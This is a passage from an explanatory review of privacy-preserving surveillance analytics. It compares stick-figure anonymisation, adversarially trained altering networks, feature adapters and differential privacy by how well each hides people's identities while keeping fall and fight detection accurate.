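A larger α puts more weight on hiding identity, while a larger β keeps the figure closer to the original. The formula rewards making the recognition network uncertain about the person rather than wrong, because wrong answers can reveal the right one. If the network always labelled women as men and men as women, an attacker would only need to reverse its answers. After each round of corrections, the recognition network trains on the altered figures, and the altering network then adjusts again.

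Moon's main design corrects each frame separately, so it can't adjust for how a person moves over time. MIRAGE also uses earlier frames. It moves each joint by 21 centimetres on average, compared with 9 for Moon's method, and moves the legs most. Both methods can run on live video.

Retargeting puts one person's movement onto another person's body. One part of the network extracts the movement from the original clip, another extracts a different person's body proportions, and a third combines them into a new stick figure. This removes the original limb lengths, which are the strongest fixed clue to identity. Carr and colleagues tested a version they had developed earlier. It needs the complete clip before it can start, so it can't be used for a live alarm, but it could protect recordings that a hospital shares with researchers.

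The table shows their results when the attacker and the data user both retrain the same type of graph network on the altered figures.

| Stick figures | Person identified | Action recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon's method | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| Retargeting | 12.2% | 55.4% |

Moon's method preserves the action almost perfectly but barely hides the person. It does much better against a passive attacker, who identified the person in only 44 per cent of clips. Moon's team got more encouraging results because they tested the method with networks trained in advance.

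MIRAGE offers more protection for a modest loss of accuracy, although the strongest adaptive attacker still identified 49.3 per cent of clips. Carr and colleagues think this is because MIRAGE changes the joints consistently, so an attacker can learn the changes. They advise against telling people that the method makes them anonymous.

A classifier trained on ordinary stick figures recognised only 37 per cent of actions after MIRAGE had altered the figures, so a station that buys a finished fall detector would have to get it retrained. If the operator instead reduced MIRAGE's corrections to 30 per cent of their normal size, an existing classifier would recognise 78 per cent of actions, but a retrained attacker would identify the person in 60 per cent of clips.

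The results for retargeting are harder to interpret because the retrained networks did worse than those trained on unaltered stick figures. After retargeting, a classifier trained on unaltered figures recognised 76 per cent of actions, against 55 per cent for a retrained one. For identification, the scores were 22 and 12 per cent. Retraining usually helps, and the researchers don't explain why it didn't here. The user and the attacker would presumably each choose whichever network works better, so 76 and 22 per cent are probably the fairer numbers to use. If so, retargeting preserves more of the action than the table suggests, but also hides less of the person's identity.

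None of these scores measures fights, because the action tests excluded actions involving two people. The scores are also averages over 49 actions, with no separate result for falls. A fall moves the whole body, so these alterations may obscure it less than they would a small gesture.

Identification rates also varied widely between people. Passive attackers almost never identified the typical person in the MIRAGE test, but one network identified the most exposed person in 44 per cent of that person's clips. The same two people were the most exposed for seven of the twelve networks. The researchers don't report why, but a limp or an unusual height could make someone easier to identify, which is the risk Schrader asked about.

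### From the laboratory to the street

The most serious objection to these measurements is that they come from a laboratory, where a Kinect recorded 40 people in three dimensions at close range, with nobody else in the way. A street camera records thousands of people in two dimensions, many of them far away or half hidden.

The number of people to tell apart matters less than one might expect. Carr and colleagues repeated their test on two other collections. Using unaltered joints, the network identified the person in 68 per cent of clips in a collection of 106 people, and in 46 per cent of clips in a collection of 100. Guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time in both. They also cite a study in which software identified more than 55,000 users of virtual-reality headsets with 94 per cent accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movement. But headsets and controllers measure position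 much more precisely than a street camera does.

Poor data is a better reason for doubt. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts typical errors in joint positions at two to four pixels. If a man 1.7 metres tall fills 85 pixels of the picture, each pixel covers two centimetres, so an error of three pixels is six centimetres. That could hide the difference between many people's thigh lengths in a single frame. Over 100 frames, random errors would largely cancel out, reducing the average error to about six millimetres. But errors that aren't random wouldn't cancel out in this way. For example, a long coat may shift the estimated position of the hip in the same direction in every frame.

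Tests outside the laboratory support the objection to some extent. Lin and colleagues note that in these tests, methods based on body models such as stick figures often identify people less well than silhouettes do, because joints contain little information about body shape. Yet their system draws the joints onto the silhouette to improve recognition, which suggests that joints contain some information about identity.

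Distance makes recognition harder still. *GaitFace* (2026) tested existing gait recognition models on people filmed from far away, and none worked well. The models used silhouettes or full-colour video, which contain more information than 17 joints, so stick figures would probably have done no better. FarSight, described earlier, performed much better on distant walkers, but it was designed for long range. Ready-made software is therefore a weak threat at that distance, but a model that an attacker trains for the conditions may be a stronger one.

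At closer range, however, people can be recognised by their movement without a depth camera. *MHRGait* uses ordinary video from a single camera. For each frame, software estimates 184 numbers that describe how the joints of the body and hands are bent, and leaves out the numbers that describe the person's build. From these alone, the system recognised walkers in SUSTech1K, the outdoor collection that includes people with bags and people walking at night, better overall than the other methods based on body models in the comparison. This approach requires much more detail than 17 flat joint positions, and the system needs the original video to obtain it. Someone who received only a basic stick figure from the operator would therefore have less information for identifying people.

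None of these studies took 17-joint stick figures from a station's own cameras and measured how often an adaptive attacker could name the passengers. Until someone does, the laboratory results are best read as a warning about what good stick figures can reveal, not as an estimate of how often people could be identified in a busy square.

An operator can't rely on poor data to hide people's identities either, because poor data also makes the detector less accurate. Carr and colleagues added random errors of about five centimetres to each joint coordinate. A graph network trained on clean data then identified the person in 22 per cent of clips, down from 75 per cent, but the same kind of network recognised only 7 per cent of actions, down from 89 per cent. With a transformer, identification fell to 14 per cent and action recognition to 29 per cent. Networks trained on noisy data would probably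 do better at both tasks. Hamburg's underground operator found that better cameras helped detection, but they would also give more exact joint positions to anyone who wanted to recognise passengers.

Conditions in a care home are much closer to those in a laboratory than conditions on a street are. The cameras stay in the same place for years, people often pass close to them, and staff could label the recordings an attacker would need to identify residents. Few residents walk in the same way, and one who uses a walking frame leans forward and hardly swings their arms. The stick figure would not show the frame, but a nurse who sees that resident every day might still recognise them.

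## Removing identity from learned features

Blurring and stick figures both depend on someone deciding in advance which parts of a recording to keep. Developers can instead train a network to remove whatever identifies people and keep the information used to detect falls and fights. Some of these networks alter the picture before the detector receives it, while others alter the features, which are the numbers the detector computes from the picture. In tests, both make it harder for software to pick up details such as sex or skin colour, often with little loss in the detector's accuracy. Researchers have seldom tested whether software can still recognise the person, and those results are less encouraging.

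### What the features contain

A network trained to recognise actions can also learn to record a person's sex, since nothing in its training prevents this, even though the task doesn't require it. Sometimes this information helps the network recognise the action. For example, if most training clips of hair brushing show women, signs that someone is a woman make "brushing hair" a better guess.

Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) created this situation on purpose in *Privacy Beyond Pixels*. They chose training clips so that women did 95 per cent of the hair-brushing and men did 95 per cent of every other action, then trained a classifier on the features of a ready-made video network. The classifier got 56 per cent of men's actions right and 47 per cent of women's. If the features had been the same for men and women performing the same action, the lopsided training clips could not have caused this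 gap.

Software can also predict such attributes directly from features. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2023), in *TeD-SPAD*, took a network that turns each clip into 2,048 numbers and trained a small second network to predict seven attributes from those numbers alone. It scored 63.2 per cent, about the same as the 62.3 per cent scored by a network given the pictures themselves.

The measure is class-based mean average precision, or cMAP. For each attribute, the attacker ranks the test pictures by its confidence that the attribute is present. cMAP averages each ranking's precision across levels of recall, then averages the results over all attributes. A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent, while a random one scores roughly the share of pictures that have the attribute, which can be more than half. Guessing scores 58 and 59 per cent on two video collections discussed below, so a drop from 76 to 70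 per cent removes about a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

The labels are also easy to misread. Most of these tests use VISPR, a collection of about 22,000 photographs from Flickr. The usual seven attributes are skin colour, gender, a whole face, part of a face, partial nudity and two kinds of relationship. None of them is the person's identity. The label "gender" means that the photograph reveals someone's gender, whether male or female, so an attacker can get part of its score just by detecting a person close to the camera.

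### Three networks in competition

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that most of the later work builds on. Like Moon's method for stick figures, it uses three competing networks, but it works on video. One network alters each frame, a second classifies the action, and a third, the attacker, predicts private information, such as who the people are.

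A classifier's error on a clip is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. The error is zero if the classifier is certain and right, and it grows as that probability falls. The altering network learns to make this total as small as possible:

action error − γ × attacker's error

The weight γ sets how much privacy counts. Suppose γ is 2, the action classifier gives the right action a probability of 0.8, and the attacker gives the right person 0.5. The errors are 0.22 and 0.69, and the total is about −1.2. If a change to the picture lowers the two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1, the total falls to about −4.2. Training therefore favours that change, although it makes the action slightly harder to recognise.

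Training alternates between two steps, as in Moon's method. First, the altering network adjusts its weights to lower the total while the other two networks stay fixed. Then the attacker trains on the newly altered video to lower its own error. Here the action classifier also keeps learning, rather than staying fixed throughout.

Even so, the altering network may learn to fool only one particular attacker. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it against up to eight attackers at once, always working against the most confident one. Every 100 rounds, they also replaced the attackers with untrained ones. Their most successful version made the attackers uncertain instead of wrong, as Moon's network does. They tested it against adaptive attackers by training ten new networks on the altered video and counting only the best one's score.

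In one experiment, seven people, in 13 different pairs, acted out eight interactions such as pushing, and the attackers had to recognise the pair. Guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

| Video | Action recognised | Pair recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| Faces blurred | 88.6% | 98.5% |
| Resolution reduced 16-fold | 64.4% | 97.2% |
| Whole bodies blurred | 54.2% | 36.3% |
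| Altering network, one attacker | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| Altering network, eight attackers, restarted | 82.2% | 47.7% |

The altering network (last row) halved identification and lowered action-recognition accuracy by less than seven points. Blurring whole bodies left fewer pairs recognisable but ruined action recognition. Training against more than one attacker also helped, since training against only one left nearly three-quarters of the pairs recognisable.

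But 47.7 per cent is still six times the rate for guessing. The test was probably also easy for the altering network. No face is visible at a sixteenth of the resolution, yet the attackers recognised almost every pair, most likely by the colours of their clothes. An altering network can remove colours without changing the movement. If the pairs had changed clothes between recordings, the attackers would have had to rely more on build and gait, which are harder to separate from the action.

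Wu and colleagues also showed 30 videos to 40 volunteers. In the altered versions, volunteers could still tell the person's gender in 36 per cent of the cases where it was actually visible, and they noticed 40 per cent of visible faces, although the researchers concluded that private attributes were "not recognizable at all". Volunteers named the action correctly in 58 per cent of the altered videos, compared with 96 per cent of the originals.

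### Removing appearance without labels

This method usually needs someone to label private attributes, which takes a lot of work. For a test collection of only 515 videos, Wu and colleagues had at least three students per video mark five attributes in every frame. The altering network learns to hide only the attributes that people label.

Dave, Chen and Shah (2022), in *SPAct*, found a way to do without labels. Two frames from the same clip usually show the same coat, face and room, but the arms and legs have moved. What the frames share is therefore mostly appearance, and what differs is mostly movement. In SPAct, the attacker tries to match frames. It learns to compute similar features for two frames from one clip and different features for frames from different clips. Its error is

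−log (similarity of the two frames from one clip ÷ sum of the first frame's similarities to all other frames in the batch)

The altering network learns to increase this error. If a woman wears a red coat, for example, removing the red makes the two frames of her harder to match. The action error penalizes the network for also removing the arm that throws a punch. Training alternates as before, first adjusting the altering network and then the other two.

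This design does little to hide how someone walks, because a stride looks different from one frame to the next. It could also remove the posture of a person lying still after a fall, which a fall detector needs, because that posture looks the same in both frames. Only the action error keeps the model from discarding it, and only if the training clips include that posture.

TeD-SPAD adapts the method to anomaly detection, which has to find the moment in a long video when something changes. SPAct trains on short clips and lets the features stay much the same throughout a video, which makes that moment harder to find. Fioresi and colleagues therefore added a rule like the one for training re-identification networks, but with moments in place of people:

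*d*(clip, altered copy of the clip) + margin < *d*(clip, clip from another moment in the same video)

The tests used UCF-Crime, which has 128 hours of surveillance footage with incidents such as fights and robberies, and XD-Violence, which has 217 hours from films, games and various cameras. The privacy scores come from VISPR.

| Video | Attributes (cMAP) | UCF-Crime (AUC) | XD-Violence (average precision) |
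|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62.3% | 0.78 | 73.7% |
| Half resolution | 55.6% | 0.76 | 62.1% |
| SPAct | 52.7% | 0.74 | 53.4% |
| TeD-SPAD | 42.2% | 0.75 | 60.3% |

TeD-SPAD hid attributes best and reduced detection performance only slightly on UCF-Crime, the only dataset whose detection result appears in the paper's abstract. On XD-Violence, where every incident is violent, it lowered average precision by 13 points, slightly more than halving the resolution did.

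The privacy result also depends heavily on the weight given to the new rule. With a weight of 0.1, cMAP was 42.2 per cent. With weights of 0.01 and 1, it was 53.8 and 55.3 per cent, both worse than without the rule. The tables give a single result for each setting, so part of TeD-SPAD's advantage may be due to chance.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the attacker's score of 42.2 per cent is too low. When the attacker worked from the features of the altered pictures rather than the pictures, it scored 52.3 per cent. Features computed from a picture can't contain anything about a person that the picture doesn't, so the extra information must have been in the altered pictures and the first attacker failed to find it. Anyone who has the pictures and the video network can compute the features, so the higher score is the fairer one. Using it reduces the privacy gain from 32 to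 17 per cent.

### Leaving out parts of the video

An altering network can also discard parts of a video. *STPrivacy* (2023) describes a system that cuts the video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a few frames. It drops blocks that aren't needed to recognize the action, such as those showing the head and face, and alters the rest to hide who is in them.

Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy*, choose the blocks more explicitly, in a method called token pruning. Their system cuts 16 frames into 1,568 blocks and passes them through a transformer, which computes how much weight to give each block. It does this twice, once for recognising the action and once for predicting private attributes. Each block then gets a score:

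weight for the action − 0.5 × weight for private attributes

At three points in the network, the system keeps the 90 per cent of blocks with the highest scores, so about 73 per cent remain at the end. It merges the dropped blocks into one extra block, because they may still help to recognise the action.

The share of blocks kept at each point determines how much the system hides. The table shows results for VP-HMDB51, a collection of clips showing 51 kinds of action, labeled for five private attributes.

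| Kept at each point | Action recognised | Attributes (cMAP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 79.6% | 70.3% |
| 80% | 69.0% | 60.3% |
| 70% | 60.1% | 55.8% |

The 2025 paper by Fioresi and colleagues reports that guessing scores 58.3 per cent on this collection. Keeping 90 per cent of the blocks therefore removes about a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing, with almost no loss of action accuracy. Keeping 70 per cent removes all of the advantage but lowers action accuracy by 21 points. This would be expected if many blocks reveal both the action and personal information, as when a block showing a bare arm throwing a punch also shows skin colour.

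The method did better on a second dataset, VP-UCF101. Keeping 90 per cent of the blocks lowered cMAP to 60.3 per cent, close to the level of guessing, while action recognition fell only from 84.9 to 81.0 per cent.

The comparison with STPrivacy is less reliable. Aslam and colleagues report that STPrivacy reduced action recognition accuracy on VP-HMDB51 from 81 to 51 per cent, but their paper also gives 52 per cent for unaltered video from the same collection. STPrivacy may therefore have lost very little accuracy and had a weaker classifier.

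### Altering the features instead of the picture

All of these methods change what the video network receives, so developers have to retrain that network on altered video. This takes a lot of computation for the largest models, which learn from millions of clips. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* presents SPLAVU, a system that avoids this retraining. It leaves the video network unchanged and adds a small network, called an adapter, after it. The video network turns a clip into a list of numbers, and the adapter turns that list into another of the same length. Every detector then works from the second list.

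The adapter learns to minimise a total with three parts:

100 × (distance the features move)² + task error − frame-matching error

The first part of SPLAVU's training error, called latent consistency, keeps the adapter's new features close to the old ones so that they remain useful for tasks outside the training. The frame-matching error comes from SPAct, except that SPLAVU takes two frames from a clip, repeats each one to make a motionless clip, and runs both through the video network. The adapter learns to make the two resulting lists of features dissimilar. The task error covers recognising actions, finding when they happen in a long video, and detecting anomalies.

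Training the adapter takes little time when the features are computed first. On one small collection, computing them took four minutes and training took less than two, compared with about three hours when the adapter trained on the video itself.

The table shows results for three video networks, from oldest to newest, before and after adding the adapter. The action scores come from Kinetics-400, a large collection of YouTube clips.

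| Video network | Attributes (cMAP) | Action recognised | UCF-Crime (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 63.6% → 41.1% | 62.7% → 62.1% | 0.777 → 0.757 |
| VideoMAE-B | 70.5% → 49.9% | 74.9% → 74.2% | 0.858 → 0.851 |
| V-JEPA-H | 72.4% → 51.4% | 77.0% → 76.6% | 0.858 → 0.848 |

For I3D, cMAP fell by 35 per cent, with almost no loss in action recognition and a small loss in anomaly detection. TeD-SPAD's features scored 52.3 per cent on the same test, and action recognition on Kinetics-400 fell to 47 per cent. For the two newer networks, cMAP fell by about 29 per cent. Newer networks recognise more actions but also reveal more about people, so an operator who upgrades the detector could lose some of the privacy gained from the adapter.

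The adapter also made the hair-brushing classifier fairer, shrinking the gap between men and women from 9.4 to 5.4 points. In recordings of older people going about their day at home, the gap shrank from 5.8 to 3.5 points. This matters for care homes, where a detector that works less well for one sex would miss more of that group's falls.

The 35 per cent figure comes from still photographs, each repeated to make a motionless clip, and the adapter also trains on motionless clips. The reduction was much smaller on clips in which people move. With the VideoMAE-B network, cMAP fell from 76.4 to 70.5 per cent on VP-HMDB51 and from 75.9 to 69.6 per cent on VP-UCF101, or about 8 per cent in each case. The adapter removed roughly a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing. An adapter trained with labelled attributes did no better, so the lack of labels does not explain the smaller reduction.

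SPLAVU works only on features that represent a whole clip as a single list of numbers, so it doesn't yet suit models that describe a scene in words, which need separate features for each part of the picture. It also can't protect the video on its way to the computer that calculates the features.

### Undoing the adapter

Fioresi and colleagues tested two ways of reversing the adapter. In one, the attacker trains a network on pairs of original and altered features to restore the originals. Predicting attributes from the restored features worked no better than guessing, which the paper presents as strong robustness. But the test shows only that this attack is weak, because an attacker who skips the restoration and trains directly on the altered features scores 70.5 per cent on VP-HMDB51, compared with 58.8 per cent with restoration.

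In the other test, the attacker has the adapter and searches for original features that would produce the altered ones. This brought cMAP back to 73.7 per cent, close to the 76.4 per cent for unprotected features. Much of the information that the adapter seemed to remove was therefore still there in another form. The paper calls this access typically unrealistic, which may be true for a stranger who steals a file, but a transport operator or software supplier would have the adapter on its own computers.

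Reconstructing the picture is much harder. Fioresi and colleagues retrained a network to draw the original frames from the single list of numbers, but it produced only faded scenes, even without the adapter. Given separate features for every part of the picture, it recovered the scene faithfully. An operator therefore reveals much less by storing one list per clip than by storing everything the network computes.

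### Hidden attributes and recognisable people

An attacker who can't tell someone's sex or skin colour may still recognise that person by build or gait, and neither is among the seven attributes in the usual test.

*Privacy Beyond Pixels* includes the clearest evidence on this point, an experiment with CASIA-B, a set of recordings of 124 people walking. Fioresi and colleagues put some recordings of each person in a gallery, then tried to match other recordings of the same people to them. They compared the features directly, without training a network to recognise gait. Random guessing would find the right person less than 1 per cent of the time.

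| Features | Attributes (cMAP) | Right person found |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| With adapter | 54.4% | 53.5% |
| With adapter trained without latent consistency | 51.7% | 26.7% |

The two versions of the adapter have attribute scores (cMAP) less than three points apart, but the attacker can find twice as many people with one as with the other. Judged by cMAP alone, the two versions would seem almost equally private.

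Wu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In a separate experiment on private attributes, reducing the resolution 16-fold lowered cMAP from 45.5 to 31.2 per cent, more than their best altering network did. Yet the same reduction left 97 per cent of the pairs recognisable. The two experiments used different videos but the same filter.

The difference between the two adapters also has a plausible explanation. Latent consistency keeps the features useful for unspecified tasks, including recognising people. Without latent consistency, the features still worked for action recognition, the only task that adapter was trained on, but failed at most other tasks. The AUC for anomaly detection on UCF-Crime fell from 0.85 to 0.66, and the features became almost useless for finding when an action happens in a long video.

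Features that work for falls and little else are a serious problem for a research laboratory, but a station that wants only a fall alarm might prefer them because they are harder to reuse for following passengers. The operator would have to train the adapter on falls, though, and retrain it for every new kind of alarm.

Even the lowest figure in the table is about 33 times the rate for guessing, and an adaptive attacker would probably find more matches than the passive ones tested. However, some of the matches may reflect clothing, because the searches repeated the same kinds of walk as the gallery and people probably wore the same clothes in both. Wu and colleagues did train their attackers on altered video, but only to tell 13 pairs apart. Neither experiment shows how often an operator could recognise a passenger from protected features a week later.

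### What differential privacy guarantees

All of these methods have been tested against only certain attackers, and they may not protect identity against stronger ones. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee against any attacker, but in its usual form it protects the people whose recordings helped train the detector rather than the people the detector monitors.

Take two sets of training data that are identical except for one record. A training method is differentially private if, for any possible result,

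probability with the record ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it + δ

Here δ is an allowance for failure, typically one in 100,000. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers usually provide this protection by adding random noise at each step of training, so that no single record has much influence on the finished network.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a care home used a certain resident's fall for training. If ε is 1, studying the finished detector can raise that to at most about 73 per cent, ignoring δ. If ε is 5, the limit is over 99 per cent, which is hardly any protection. The guarantee applies to each record separately. If each clip counts as a record and the resident appears in 50 clips, the resident has much less protection than any single clip.

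Stronger privacy guarantees reduce accuracy. Ul Amin and colleagues cite a 2024 system for recognising actions in video that was 76 per cent accurate with ε at 5, but only about 45 per cent accurate with ε at 1, the stronger guarantee. Developers could also add noise to the recording itself. The TeD-SPAD paper mentions one anomaly detector that works from noisy reconstructions of the picture, but the detector's developers measured only image quality, not whether anyone could recognise the people.

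Differential privacy protects only the people whose data was used to train the detector. If a woman who is not in the training data trips on a platform, a detector trained this way receives the same picture of her as any other detector, and the features it computes may identify her just as well. The guarantee would protect her only if the operator later used her fall to train a new version.

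## The trade-off between detection and identifiability

Most of the techniques described so far lose some detection accuracy to make people harder to identify. To compare them, an operator needs a detection score, such as recall for falls at a fixed number of false alarms, and an identification score, such as the share of clips in which the strongest adaptive attacker picks the right person. Each method can then be plotted on a chart of the two scores, with a separate point for each setting, such as light or heavy blur.

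One system dominates another if it detects more falls and fights and reveals less about people's identities. The frontier consists of the systems that no other system dominates. The four systems in this table are invented.

| Invented system | Falls detected | Person identified |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 40% |
| C | 75% | 50% |
| D | 60% | 10% |

B detects more falls than C and reveals fewer people, so there is no reason to choose C. Among A, B and D, better detection comes with more identification, so the scores alone don't determine which is best. A hospital that insists on catching at least 85 per cent of falls would choose B over A, unless the few extra falls A catches matter more to it than privacy. An operator that accepts identification in at most one clip in five has to choose D, which misses four falls in ten.

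Practical limits can rule out further options. Retargeting, for example, can't run on live video, however well it scores. Processing time is another limit. A camera recording 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds to process each frame, and Ul Amin and colleagues estimate that steps such as extracting stick figures add 5 to 50 milliseconds per frame.

### Eight versions of the same clips

Real trade-off frontiers are rare because few researchers test several methods on the same video against the same identification attacks. Chen and colleagues did this with 50 clips. They plotted identification against how realistic the altered video looked, but they also measured how closely an action classifier's output on each altered clip matched its output on the original. The table uses that score, where 100 is a perfect match.

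| Version | Action score | Identified by appearance | Identified by gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 95% | 83% |
| Face replaced | 86 | 98% | 77% |
| Body replaced by Sun and colleagues' system | 78 | 64% | 70% |
| Person changed by a general video editor | 67 | 50% | 72% |
| Body replaced one frame at a time | 61 | 33% | 75% |
| Body replaced by Chen and colleagues' system | 61 | 25% | 43% |
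| Whole body blurred | 56 | 79% | 62% |
| Whole body masked | 45 | 6% | 21% |

Blur is a poor choice because Chen and colleagues' system preserves slightly more of the action and hides identity much better. Replacing the face offers no protection against an attacker who identifies people by their general appearance. With only 50 clips, the difference between 95 and 98 per cent means little.

Which methods are on the frontier also depends on the attacker. The video editor and the frame-by-frame method are both on it when the attacker recognizes people by appearance, but Sun and colleagues' system dominates both when the attacker uses gait recognition. All the attackers were passive, so adaptive ones might change the ranking again.

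A system's position on the chart also depends on the test. Sun and colleagues reported that an attacker found the right person in only 3 per cent of searches after their system had replaced the body, compared with 64 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues matched people within a single clip, where the surroundings match too. Scores from different papers therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

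Testing each method at only one setting can also mislead, since a method may look more useful only because it changes the picture less. *StablePrivacy* addresses this by varying the strength of its filter. One part of the system copies some structure from the original picture, including hints of clothing. At about the same level of privacy, the system scored 9.5 points higher on usefulness with this part than without it, so the part did more than weaken the filter.

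Sometimes the best choice is to leave the video unaltered. Nizielski found that hiding the background made actions harder to recognise, while attackers could still guess people's attributes about as well as before. However, a visible background can reveal where someone was, a risk that test did not measure.

### How much an alarm has to reveal

Better methods can reduce some of these losses. Whether any loss is unavoidable depends on how closely the behaviour and the person's identity are linked. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) proved limits that apply to any method of turning data into features.

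If the features keep everything needed to tell whether someone fell, they must reveal at least as much about the person as the fall itself does. If they must instead reveal nothing about which of two people is in the picture, the most they can keep about falls is

uncertainty about the fall − Δ × uncertainty about the person

Here Δ is the difference between the two people's chances of falling in a given clip. If they fall equally often, Δ is zero and hiding identity doesn't make fall detection any less accurate. If one of them falls in every clip and the other never does, Δ is 1, and no system can detect falls without revealing which person is in the clip.

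Suppose a care home has 1,000 clips each of two residents. The woman falls in 20 of hers and the man in 10 of his, so Δ is 0.01. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Uncertainty about which resident is in a clip is one bit, and uncertainty about whether the clip shows a fall is only 0.11 bits because falls are rare. Hiding the person completely would therefore lose 0.01 of those 0.11 bits, or about 9 per cent of the information about falls.

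A perfect alarm would sound 20 times for the woman and 10 times for the man. Anyone who heard it and guessed that the woman had fallen would be right two times in three. To remove this clue, the system would have to sound the alarm equally often for both. With a simple yes-or-no alarm, it could do this by raising ten false alarms for the man or ignoring ten of the woman's falls. Few care homes would accept either option to hide such a weak clue.

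The least revealing system that still catches every fall outputs only the alarm. Blurred video, stick figures and learned features all contain more than a yes or no, so they can reveal more about identity than fall detection requires. Operators may have good reasons to keep the extra information, such as letting an officer check the alert. But data that has to serve more uses has to contain more information, as the two versions of Fioresi and colleagues' adapter suggest.

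### A fall and a shuffle

A fall comes close to the favourable case because most falls look much alike, whoever the person is. The main link to identity is that some people fall much more often than others. If one resident had ten of the home's last twelve falls, staff who receive an alarm without a name will suspect that resident first. Blurring the picture more heavily can't remove this clue.

Suppose the home also wants a warning when someone shuffles, because it treats shuffling as a sign that a fall may be coming. If only one of its 20 residents shuffles, the warning identifies her. A system that hid whether she was the person in the picture could not give that warning. If five residents shuffled, the warning would only show that it was one of those five.

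Staff might prefer a warning that a resident's walk has changed since last month. To give it, the system has to link both recordings to the same person, which is re-identification. A camera in her own room could make the comparison without recognising her walk, but its location would then identify her. The home can limit who receives the information, but the system can't produce the warning without linking it to a person.

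### Why real systems reveal more than they need to

A fall alarm needs little information about identity, but in practice detectors may need more of it to make up for poor data. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes between a limit set by the task and a stricter one set by the available data. The paper is about fairness between groups, but the distinction applies to cameras too.

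For example, a distant camera may not show clearly whether a man is falling or dropping heavily into a chair. A system with data on how he usually sits down could distinguish the two more accurately. Hiding his identity would then reduce accuracy, even if he falls no more often than anyone else. A better camera could remove this problem, but not the limit set by the task.

Dehdashtian and colleagues also examined features from more than 1,000 existing image models, and most fell far short of the best balance possible even with the available data. This suggests that a poor balance often comes from the method rather than an unavoidable conflict, though they did not test fall detectors.

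Training methods may be part of the problem. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe the training goal as making this total as small as possible:

(1 − λ) × error on the task + λ × dependence on the private attribute

When λ is 0, training gives no weight to privacy. Raising λ towards 1 and retraining each time produces a series of points along the frontier. The methods with competing networks described earlier use an attacker's failure as a proxy for independence between the features and the private attribute. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that even when the attacker fails, the features may still depend on the attribute in ways the training doesn't penalise. This helps explain why a newly trained attacker can succeed where the one used in training failed.

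### What 32 studies tested

It is hard to tell how close current systems are to the frontier because researchers test them in such different ways. For their 2026 survey, Ul Amin and colleagues screened 885 records and kept 32 papers, no two of which used the same test. Only about 10 per cent of the papers used a formal definition of privacy, such as differential privacy. Fewer than 10 per cent tested against adaptive attackers, and fewer than 15 per cent checked whether their results held on a second dataset. About 40 per cent released their code.

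Despite this, the survey puts the different kinds of method in a single ranking of how well they trade accuracy against privacy. Stick figures and similar methods come out best, with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy and a "privacy improvement" of 60 to 80 per cent. Networks that learn what to hide come next, and differential privacy comes last. This ranking is unreliable because it combines results measured against different attackers and on different datasets. The survey also treats hiding someone's appearance on camera and protecting the people in the training data as the same kind of protection.

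The survey's account of individual studies also needs checking against the original papers. It expands cMAP as "confusion-matrix average precision", but the term means class-based mean average precision. For a 2022 study by Wu and colleagues, it gives a fall in accuracy from 98 to 84 per cent in one passage and from 84 to about 70 per cent in another.

Ul Amin and colleagues propose a common test protocol with five parts:

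- Researchers report accuracy on a dataset's official test split, both overall and for each action.
- They measure privacy with cMAP, using a fixed attacker, or with the ε of differential privacy.
- They state what the attacker can access, what it knows about the protection and how they trained it.
- They publish their code and compare their method with at least three others.
- The field adopts these requirements in three phases.

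The order of the phases weakens the protocol. The first phase requires researchers only to report overall accuracy, one privacy measure and the type of attacker, and to publish their code and data splits. The second also requires accuracy for each action. The protocol doesn't explicitly require adaptive attackers or a second dataset until the third phase, so researchers could meet the first phase's requirements without running the tests most likely to reveal a weakness.

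The proposed privacy thresholds are also hard to defend. A cMAP below 0.2 counts as strict privacy, below 0.4 as moderate and below 0.6 as loose. But guessing scores 0.58 and 0.59 on the two video collections discussed earlier, so a system that revealed nothing would be rated only "loose" on them. The attacker's advantage over guessing would be a fairer measure. The protocol also averages identity with attributes such as age and clothing, so a method could score well by hiding clothes while leaving people recognisable.

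### When average accuracy hides missed falls

Suppose a system recognises 50 actions, each with 80 per cent accuracy, and a privacy filter then makes it miss every fall. If the test has equal numbers of clips for each action, average accuracy drops only to 78.4 per cent. Readers of a published table would see little loss of accuracy, although the system would be useless as a fall alarm.

Carr and colleagues report a five-point loss for MIRAGE, averaged over 49 actions. That average could likewise reflect a small loss on every action or a near-total loss on about three of them.

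Broad action scores can also reflect the surroundings. When Chen and colleagues masked whole bodies, pose software found only 8 per cent of the people, but the action score was still 45 out of 100. In their museum recordings, the score stayed at 84 after masking, although the software found fewer than half of the people. A classifier can evidently produce similar output when little of the person is visible, but a fall detector needs more of the person to be visible.

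An operator choosing a fall alarm needs to know what share of falls it detects with and without the privacy filter, and how many false alarms it raises per camera per day. A balanced test doesn't measure that false alarm rate.

### From 40 people to a station

An identification rate measured on a gallery of 40 people can't simply be applied to a station. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for forecasting the rate in a larger gallery from results in smaller ones. If a method picks the right person 99 per cent of the time among 100 people and 80 per cent among 1,000, the formula predicts about 21 per cent among 10,000.

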